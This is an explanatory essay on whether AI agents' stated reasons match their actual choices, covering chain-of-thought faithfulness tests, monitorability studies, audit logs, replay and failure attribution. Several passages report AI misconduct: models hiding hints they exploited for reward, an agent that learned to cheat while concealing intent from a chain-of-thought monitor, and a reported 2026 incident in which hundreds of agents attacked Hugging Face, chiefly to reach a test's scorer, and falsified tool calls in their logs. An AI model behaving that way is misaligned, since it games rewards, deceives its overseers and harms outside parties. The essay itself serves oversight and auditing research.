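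Requiring agents to deliberate may change the reasons they give more than it changes their behaviour. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to deliberate with agents that could choose to, in tests of whether they resisted temptation over many turns. Among the reasons agents gave when they failed, weighing costs against benefits was more common with compulsory deliberation (36.1 per cent, against 32.6), and impulse was less common (35.6 per cent, against 39.4). Someone reading only these reasons would have thought compulsory deliberation made the agents slightly more careful, but their odds of failure were 10 per cent higher.

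Who writes the alternatives may matter too. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into their models' reasoning to discourage blackmail, including some that pointed to other options. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail, but sentences with the same meanings that the model had generated at that point in its reasoning changed it much more, in some cases eliminating it. A reminder that the harness pastes in may therefore have less effect than a list the agent writes. Training may matter as well. In *PRIOR* (2026), shortening the reasoning before tool calls in a model's training examples lowered its later accuracy from 67.9 to 65.9 per cent.

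### A comparison that would isolate the effect

None of these experiments measured which tool agents picked when they were required to list the tools they rejected. A company or researcher could measure this by giving the same requests to four versions of an agent, with the tools in random order.

| Version | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Plain | The tool call only |
| List after | The tool's name, then the options and reasons |
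| List before | The options and reasons, then the tool's name |
| Filler before | A restatement of the request, as long as a typical list, then the tool's name |

A difference between "plain" and "list after" would show the effect of asking, since the list comes too late to influence that call. A difference between "list before" and "filler before" would show that the content of the list matters and not just the extra writing, which *Brief Is Better* suggests can have a large effect by itself. The experimenter would count calls to each tool, wrong and invalid calls, and tokens. Reasoning models should be tested with reasoning on and off, because a model asked for a list may draft it in its chain of thought, which would obscure the difference between the versions.

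If the plain agent used `email_send` 78 per cent of the time, the experiment would need about 310 different requests per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 68 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

If listing options changed an agent's choices, the company would have to require the list in every run or in none. An agent that listed its options only during audits would produce records of choices it might not make otherwise.

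## Whether the reason an agent states is the reason it acted

The office agent gave "Reliable delivery, and recommended for reports" as its reason for choosing `email_send`. That fits the tool's description, but the model might have picked the tool because it came first in the list or because its parameters had familiar names, and then written a plausible reason.

People also give explanations that aren't the reason they acted. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026), a philosophy paper on consciousness and chain of thought, describes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated to treat epilepsy. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, the patient stood up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech and hadn't seen the word, still produced a fluent explanation. Šekrst notes that Anthropic found something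 similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the rhyming-couplet experiment. When given an answer, the model sometimes wrote plausible reasoning to support that answer instead of reporting the computation that had produced it.

Many researchers treat a model's reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable. A stated reason is faithful if it names what produced the choice. To test this, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the choice changes.

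### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

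*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that a model's internal reasoning may be too complex for anyone to determine. But a researcher who plants a hint knows at least one thing that influenced the answer.

The best-known test of whether models acknowledge the hints they use is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Rewarding correct answers in training made the models' stated reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned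 doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, including several current in early 2026. Text hints switched the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation, but the kind of hint mattered a lot.

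| Hint | What the model read | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the input contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

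The delivery firm's "Recommended for reports" is most like the professor's endorsement, which the models acknowledged only about half the time. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A supplier's recommendation looks like a helpful hint, so if the same pattern holds for tools, agents will often leave it out of their stated reasons.

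Where the model writes its reason may also matter. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. Part of the gap may simply be because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room to mention the hint. The gap is still a problem for decision records, because the reason field in a tool call is part of the model's output, like the final answer, and a company whose provider withholds the chain of thought may have nothing else to read.

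### What a missing mention shows

These percentages depend heavily on what the researcher counts as an acknowledgement. Young also tried a second method, a keyword search with three other models judging the unclear cases, and the overall rate was 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's main rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure from the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

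A model can also switch answers without using the hint, as METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. Such accidental switches matter most in tests where the hint gives the correct answer, as in an earlier Anthropic evaluation. They should be rarer in Young's test, where the hints pointed to wrong answers and the temperature was zero, but Young compared only one run with the hint to one run without it. The office agent's choices vary between runs on the same input, so a test of its reasons would need several runs of each version.

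*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness assumes a model's computation can be turned cleanly into a step-by-step story. Any short account of a complicated computation leaves things out, and an incomplete reason isn't necessarily false. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the officer much. If the agent would have used the company's own server without the recommendation, a reason that omits the recommendation lacks the fact the officer most needs.

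A model can give its real reason for an answer without mentioning everything it read. In 67 to 76 per cent of the cases in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue. Many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either, and the paper treats this as hidden unfaithfulness. But a cue that made no difference to the answer wasn't a reason for it, so a statement of why the model answered as it did can leave the cue out, though a list of everything the model considered should include it.

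### When the task needs the reasoning

METR accepts that models leave things out of their written reasoning but argues that the text can still be very informative. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use a simple clue, such as "the answer is A", without mentioning it. If the clue takes several steps to solve, the model has to work through them somewhere, and writing them down helps.

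To test this, METR gave models hard maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. A correct answer with a clue was therefore good evidence that the model had used it. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or computer code. METR also measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning. Among the 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't solve that way, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

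METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without being told whether there had been a clue. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on the simplest clues, which models often failed to acknowledge.

This is strong evidence that reasoning text helps a monitor, but much weaker evidence that stated reasons are true. METR counted a run as faithful if the model either acknowledged the clue or showed the main steps in solving it. In one example, a model writes that it learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives the answer. This counts as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the model didn't learn it in a dream. When METR checked only whether the model mentioned the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex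 clues. A monitor could still detect the calculation in the dream example, but a decision record would list the dream as the model's reason.

A company with many agent runs would also get many false alarms. Suppose a supplier's recommendation changes 100 of 10,000 tool choices. A detector with METR's error rates would flag about 99 of the 100 changed choices and about 376 of the 9,900 unchanged ones.

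METR had to press the models hard to use the clues, and it cautions that simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, may leave no trace in the reasoning. Picking one of three email tools is probably similar, because the model can read "Recommended" and name the tool without intermediate steps. Dividing a large report among several sub-agents within a budget takes more working out, so the reasoning should reveal more about that choice. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, so results from 2025 may overstate how monitorable current models are.

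### Asking a model for its decision weights

Hint tests measure whether a model mentions an influence unprompted. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models directly how much weight they gave each factor and compared their answers with the choices they made. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing a log of an agent's criteria.

They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. The options always differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker picked whichever option o had the higher score:

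score(o) = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights and o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, adjusted to a common scale.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights behind those choices. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models therefore couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices, and common sense was little help because a decision-maker such as Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

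The table gives the correlation between stated weights and weights estimated from the choices. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| What the models reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The random preferences, before learning them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The random preferences, after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports about other decision-makers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
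| Preferences that the researchers hadn't trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers, whose preferences the models inferred themselves. Training on accurate reports improved these answers too, so the models hadn't just learned to repeat weights from earlier training.

The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, and even a correlation of this size leaves many errors. If the stated and estimated weights followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the model would get the direction of a preference wrong about 32 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.54, and about 23 per cent of the time at 0.75.

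Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training the models to make certain choices may also have taught them to describe the matching preferences without inspecting how they choose. Common sense could explain some of the accuracy in the last two rows, since those preferences weren't random. The experiments also covered only two models, both from 2024, and only choices between options with clear numerical attributes. A tool description has no number for how reliable the tool sounds, and an agent asked about its criteria may not mention the order in which the tools were listed.

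### Stated intentions and real tool calls

The easiest thing to check in an agent is whether it calls the tool it said it would call. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, use this as part of a wider comparison of agents' habits. Their judge model looks for four kinds of disagreement between an agent's declared intention and its action:

- The agent says it will call one tool and calls another.
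- It calls the right tool with different arguments.
- It says it will call a tool and never does.
- It makes a call that it hasn't announced and that nothing earlier in the conversation explains.

Yang and colleagues use these categories to judge whether two models behave alike, and don't report how often each kind of disagreement occurs. A low rate of disagreement wouldn't show that the agents' stated reasons were true, just as a high fidelity score in the Agent Execution Record wouldn't.

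Their other results are more relevant to stated reasons. They scored models separately on how closely their wording and their tool use resembled those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 16 models from other companies, the two scores correlated at only 0.49. When they trained a smaller model on 200 of Claude's runs, its wording score rose from 2.03 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but its agreement with Claude about which optional tools to use rose only from 55 to 60 per cent. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a model can learn to sound like another without choosing tools the same way.

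The software around the model can also be a major cause of an agent's choice, and the agent's stated reason may leave it out. In a preliminary comparison on 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on optional tools 21 per cent of the time in a simple framework and 76 per cent of the time in a framework with added instructions, such as to combine several actions. An agent that explained its choice only by the user's request would omit this influence, much as the model in Baeldung's parking example didn't mention its instruction to call at least two tools.

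Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, tried to test an agent's evidence by removing it. Their agent estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows a particular problem, such as an enlarged heart, and can call a tool that looks for evidence. In 77 cases where the agent had adopted the evidence, they masked the part of the image it had used and ran the agent again. Its Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470, meaning its estimates became less accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (1 if the problem is there and 0 if it isn't).

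Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the evidence was integral to the agent's decisions. They didn't test the agent with a different part of the image masked. In a separate test of the evidence tool, masking the regions that people had marked as important lowered its score by 0.133, and masking random regions lowered it by 0.084, so much of the drop may come from masking any part of the image. They also describe the evidence score in the tested configuration as coming from a non-visual source, so it is unclear what the mask removed. An agent that always answered "50 per cent" would have had a Brier score of 0.25, so this one was doing badly even before they masked anything.

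Removing the stated evidence is still a good test. The office agent cited reliable delivery, so the company could rerun the choice without any information about reliability. If the agent still picked `email_send` just as often, reliability probably wasn't the reason.

### When good-looking reasons earn rewards

Training can make stated reasons less trustworthy while making them look better. Šekrst describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored an agent's chain of thought for signs of cheating. When training put too much pressure on the reasoning, the agent learned to cheat while hiding its intent. Similarly, an office agent rewarded for reasons that reviewers like might learn to write "keeps confidential data secure" without being any more careful about where the data go.

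The pressure can also be indirect. Šekrst summarises a warning from Korbak and colleagues that the same model parameters produce both the reasoning and the final output, so training that rewards only polished output can change the reasoning too. If training rewards only correct results, the reasoning may instead drift away from language people can read, because nothing rewards keeping it readable.

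Developers try to keep graders, the people or programs that score a model's work during training, from seeing its chain of thought. Plunkett and colleagues report a widespread view that training frontier models directly on their chain of thought is unsafe because it could encourage deception. But this precaution doesn't cover the reason field in a tool call, which is part of the output. A grader that scores the call may see that field and reward a convincing entry. Where a provider releases the chain of thought, it may be better evidence of why the agent acted than the decision record, though it is longer and less tidy.

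A company can create some of the same pressure without training a model, for example by trying ten wordings for the reason field and keeping the one whose reasons its auditors like best. It would do better to keep the wording whose reasons best match the measured causes of the agent's choices. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on a similar principle, using the true weights as the right answers, so that an attractive but wrong report counted as an error. They suggest that such training might make the chain of thought more faithful without grading it directly.

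### Comparing stated criteria with measured ones

The company could test its own agent in the same way. It would estimate the agent's criteria from repeated choices, as Li and colleagues did with their logit model, and then ask the agent what its criteria are. The table shows what it might find for the email tools. All the figures are invented, and those for the effects of storage and the recommendation come from the earlier example of 100 repeated requests.

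| Feature of the tool | Measured increase in how often the agent picks it | Importance the agent states, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on the company's server, when the descriptions mention it | 55 points | 90 |
| "Recommended for reports" in its description | 43 points | 10 |
| First place in the list | 20 points | 0 |
| A fuller description | 12 points | 40 |
| No failed deliveries last month | 1 point | 60 |

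The agent is right that storage matters to its choices, but it greatly understates the effect of the recommendation and overstates that of reliability. The officer could give more credence to what the agent says about storage and little to "reliable delivery" wherever it appears in the records. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.21, but five features are too few to conclude much from it. Plunkett and colleagues compared 500 weights, five for each of 100 kinds of choice. The company could extend the comparison to other tools and its sub-agents, with features such as price, speed and who runs them.

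Researchers testing whether an agent accurately reports its criteria should question it in a new session, so that it can't infer them from its recent choices. They should also ask a different model, or a person who has seen the tool descriptions, to guess the agent's criteria. If those guesses are as accurate as the agent's report, the report may reflect only common sense about what makes a good email tool.

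The company should also compare the reasons the agent gave for individual calls. In this example, the agent gives the recommendation an importance of only 10, yet it cited the recommendation when it chose `email_send`. On this point, the reason it gave at the time was more accurate than its general description of itself. To see whether that is typical, the company could rerun each request several times with and without the recommendation, find the requests where removing the recommendation clearly changed the agent's usual choice, and count how many of the original reasons for those requests mentioned it.

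The comparison would tell the company which stated criteria deserve a place in its log and which ones it has to measure from choices.

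## Whether a choice can be explained after the event

The office agent had finished its work a week before the security officer opened the trace. It was too late to ask for a decision record, so any explanation had to come from what was left. An investigator can then read the saved log, ask the agent why it made the choice, or run the decision again. How much each method can establish depends largely on what was kept at the time.

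### Reading the saved log

Vispute and Kadam, whose Agent Execution Record has an agent state its intent at every step, argue that nobody can in general recover those intents later from the state that agent software saves. They define the saved state at step k as

S_k = (M_k, C_k, T_k)

where M is the message history so far, C is the framework's working variables, and T is the set of tool calls with their arguments and results.

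Vispute and Kadam's main example is the database fault, where the agent could check the listeners at the second step for two different reasons. It may be working through the layers of the system from top to bottom, or it may have noticed "TNS", the name of Oracle's networking layer, in an error message. The call and the resulting state are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which reason applied. They add that a tool's output doesn't include what the agent concluded from it, and that the agent might not write down how the result changed its strategy.

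The example is less troubling if the log is complete. A language model's hidden states depend on the text it has read and written so far, and random draws affect later steps only through the tokens they produce. If two runs of the same model have exactly the same text up to the call, essentially the same computation produced both calls. Any difference in reasons must therefore come with a difference in the text, such as a plan to check each layer or a remark about "TNS". Vispute and Kadam assume that an investigator can read the full text of every model response, so the log would contain that difference. But if a provider withholds the chain of thought, the log can miss it, because the runs can differ in text that the company never received.

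Vispute and Kadam accept that someone could extract reasons from the saved text. Their stronger claim is that the results wouldn't be comparable across runs, because models word the same reason differently and sometimes leave it out. A compulsory field does put an entry in the same place for every run. But the intents in their example are free-form sentences, so a company that wanted to count how often its agents worked from top to bottom would still have to sort thousands of sentences by meaning.

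Even a full chain of thought may not explain why an agent chose a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues took a preliminary look at the short chains of thought their models wrote, and it suggested that the models often didn't justify picking that particular tool. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide enough evidence. They compare logging methods by whether the logs cover context, inputs and results, running data such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. They have no separate criterion for options the agent passed over.

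### Asking the agent

The officer could reopen the session and ask the agent why it used `email_send`. The model would generate an answer from the text in its input, which might include the instruction, the 12 tool definitions and the call. If the 180 tokens of reasoning were still there, it could quote them. It would have no other record of the choice, because nobody saved the hidden states that produced the call.

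If the same model reads exactly the same text again, however, it computes nearly the same hidden states, and its answer can draw on those as well as on the words. Agent software often prevents this. Some providers leave earlier reasoning out of later turns, and on long tasks the harness may compact the history to save room. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as replacing the transcript with a summary that keeps current constraints, open decisions and finished work, and drops the exploration that led to them. That exploration would usually include the rejected tools. The paper warns that errors in such a summary are silent and that nobody can correct them once the original is gone. An agent questioned after compaction can explain its choice only from the summary. If the company has since switched to a newer model, the explanation comes from a model that didn't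 make the choice.

Experiments on self-explanation have had mixed results. In the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found the alternative rhyme, Anthropic's researchers also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one, in which one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

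*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models for privileged self-knowledge. The researchers asked each model to judge sentences, then compared its answers with the probabilities it gave those sentences. They found no evidence that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than the probabilities of a very similar model.

Some results are positive. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

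Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the officer's question. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's hidden states for the earlier text, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal states. An agent may therefore have some ability to tell whether an action was its own, but the made-up reasons suggest that its explanation of why it acted may be unreliable.

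Training may help a model explain its choices. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used interpretability methods to find correct answers to questions about a model's internals, including which parts of an input had influenced its output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, models could answer some new questions of this kind. They generally explained themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. This fits the finding by Plunkett and colleagues that training on accurate reports improves a model's account of its own preferences. The paper doesn't establish how well an ordinary office agent without this training would explain a single choice of tool.

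The officer should treat the agent's answer as a hypothesis to test, and word the question carefully. Asking "Why didn't you use `send_email`?" puts that option in the model's input, and the model can then give reasons for rejecting a tool that never affected its choice. It would be better to ask an open question first and save the answer before naming any alternative.

### Running the decision again

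Vispute and Kadam describe two kinds of replay besides mock replay, which reuses the recorded tool results. Narrate mode lets a reader step through the saved steps without running anything. Live replay runs the original plan on the current systems. It is useful for checking whether a fault has gone away, but not for explaining an old choice, because the systems have changed since. The officer needs a mock replay with the original model, stopped before it can send another email.

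The company would have to have kept the following:

| What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | A different model makes the choice |
| Full input, including system instructions and any earlier reasoning | The model chooses in response to different text |
| Every tool definition, in its original order | The options or their positions change |
| Results of earlier tool calls | `finance_writer` returns a different draft, or a search finds new files |
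| Sampling settings, such as temperature | The same preferences lead to different shares of calls |
| Version and settings of the harness | The search stage passes on other tools, or a permission rule has changed |

Tests by Blankenstein and colleagues give reasons for several of these requirements. Rewording the system instructions shifted which tools the models favoured, and raising the temperature modestly weakened the strongest preferences. Which tools were on the list mattered more than how many there were. Even a careful record can fail to meet these requirements. The sample Agent Execution Record, for example, leaves out the temperature and the list of available tools.

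The model itself may be the hardest part to preserve. The silent update spoiled Blankenstein and colleagues' DeepSeek tests because they had called the model by a general name that always led to the latest version. They noticed only because the model's choices in some groups of tools varied unusually widely between runs, and the variation disappeared when they repeated the tests. An officer who reran one old decision would have had no other runs to compare, and might have attributed the new model's preferences to the original model. A company can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version where the provider offers one, but it can't rerun the decision once the provider retires that version.

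The officer can't do a proper rerun from the trace because its default settings left out the prompts and tool definitions. The officer could try to rebuild the input from the director's instruction, the emailed report and the current tool descriptions. The trace shows that the model received 6,300 tokens before it chose `email_send`, which allows a rough check. A rebuilt input of 5,700 tokens would be missing something, but one of 6,300 could still be wrong, for example because two tools are in the wrong order. A saved hash of the original input would have shown whether the rebuilt input matched it exactly.

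With a good copy, the officer could rerun the choice with and without the word "Recommended", but even exact reruns can't always show what happened in the original run. In the database example, the same starting input might lead the model to work from top to bottom in 60 runs out of 100 and react to "TNS" in the other 40. If the provider had withheld the reasoning, no number of reruns would show which happened the first time.

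### Finding the agent responsible

Explaining an outcome is harder when several agents contributed to it, because the investigator must first find the choice that mattered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could do this by reading logs. It used failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, people labeled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step where a correction would have made the run succeed.

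Researchers tested three ways of using a model to find which agent and step caused a failure: giving it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly halve the log to narrow down the location. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than guessing.

Later methods improve on this, mostly by considering what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model infer why an agent went wrong, propose a minimal correction and predict, without carrying out the corrected run, whether it would have succeeded. The method found the decisive step in 47.5 per cent of failures from automatically built systems, against 16.7 per cent for its baseline, and in 29.3 per cent of the harder failures from hand-built systems, against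 12.1 per cent.

*AgenTracer* (2025) used actual replays to create its training data. Its researchers labelled failures by correcting steps and rerunning the task, and planted errors in successful runs. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this data and reported that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18 per cent on the 2025 benchmark. These results are about a year old and don't show how well current frontier models would do.

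The office agent's case may have no decisive step. If failure means that unpublished figures left the company, the officer has to correct both the choice of `finance_writer` and the email sent through `email_send`, because either one alone would still leak the figures. Treating the two choices as separate failures would be more useful, but somebody must decide to do that before a model can assign blame. Even then, finding the step that caused a leak wouldn't explain why the agent took it.

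### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an unusually large attempt to reconstruct why agents acted as they did.

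The investigators had far more to read than the security officer. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow assignments from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

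About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators couldn't use the other two methods on that model, because they could neither question it nor rerun its decisions. Their account of its motives therefore rests on what its agents wrote at the time.

To study those motives, they took 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label every motive it found in the agents' transcripts.

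| Motive that the model found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored, or gaining access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent was meant to test | 25 |
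| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labels average nearly four motives per agent. When the model had to pick one primary motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues therefore say that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" interest in the scorer. They note that the two leading motives were often hard to separate and that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Wijk and colleagues also say they didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully.

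The high count for the scorer is fairly good evidence that the agents discussed it in their written reasoning, at least among those that joined in the busiest hour, but weaker evidence about why they joined. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90 per cent soon took part, so the example of the others may have strongly influenced even agents that never mentioned it. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. An experiment could have tested both explanations by rerunning the agents' decisions without the messages from other agents, or with a model that hadn't had that training. But the investigators had no access to the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training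 runs, and acknowledged that they could take weeks or months.

The log was also incomplete and in places false. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so the log showed one command while another ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but better falsifications would have been harder to find. Audit log designs in this field assume that the agent can't alter the record, but some of these agents had partly managed to do so.

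Three people also couldn't read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. For example, it omitted a large amount of data from a chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analyzing. When one agent gave harmful code an innocent label, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't plainly describe this as deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

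GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that this will probably change in future investigations.

More data and time did change what the investigators believed. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand. The office agent's run was one of the simpler ones. If the company had saved the agent's full input and reasoning, the officer could have read everything relevant in an afternoon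 and then rerun the choice with the same model.
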